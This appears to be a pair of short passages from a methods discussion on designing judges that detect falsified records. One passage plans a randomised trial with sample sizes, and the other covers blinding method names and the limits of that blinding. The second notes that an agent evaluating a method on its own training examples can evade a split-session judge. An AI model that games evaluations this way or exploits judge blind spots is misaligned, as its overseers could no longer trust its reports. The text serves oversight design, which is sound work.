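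A proper trial would randomly assign records to a judge that sees everything at once or to one that grades the evidence before seeing the conclusion. The main outcome would be the difference in how often each judge detects falsified records with expected and unexpected conclusions. If the ordinary judge detects 25% of those with expected conclusions and 50% of those with unexpected ones, and the evidence-first judge detects 50% of both, the trial would need about 118 falsified records in each of the four groups, or 472 in all. It would also need intact records, because grading the evidence first may just make a judge flag more records, whether or not they are falsified.

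Renaming the methods will not always hide them. If the code for method X includes a step that discards examples people marked as wrong, the judge can tell which method it is. The developer could give the code to one session and the scores to another. But if the agent tested one method on its own training examples, neither session could detect the error, because finding it requires comparing the code with the data behind the scores. To make that comparison, a judge has to see everything, including which method won.
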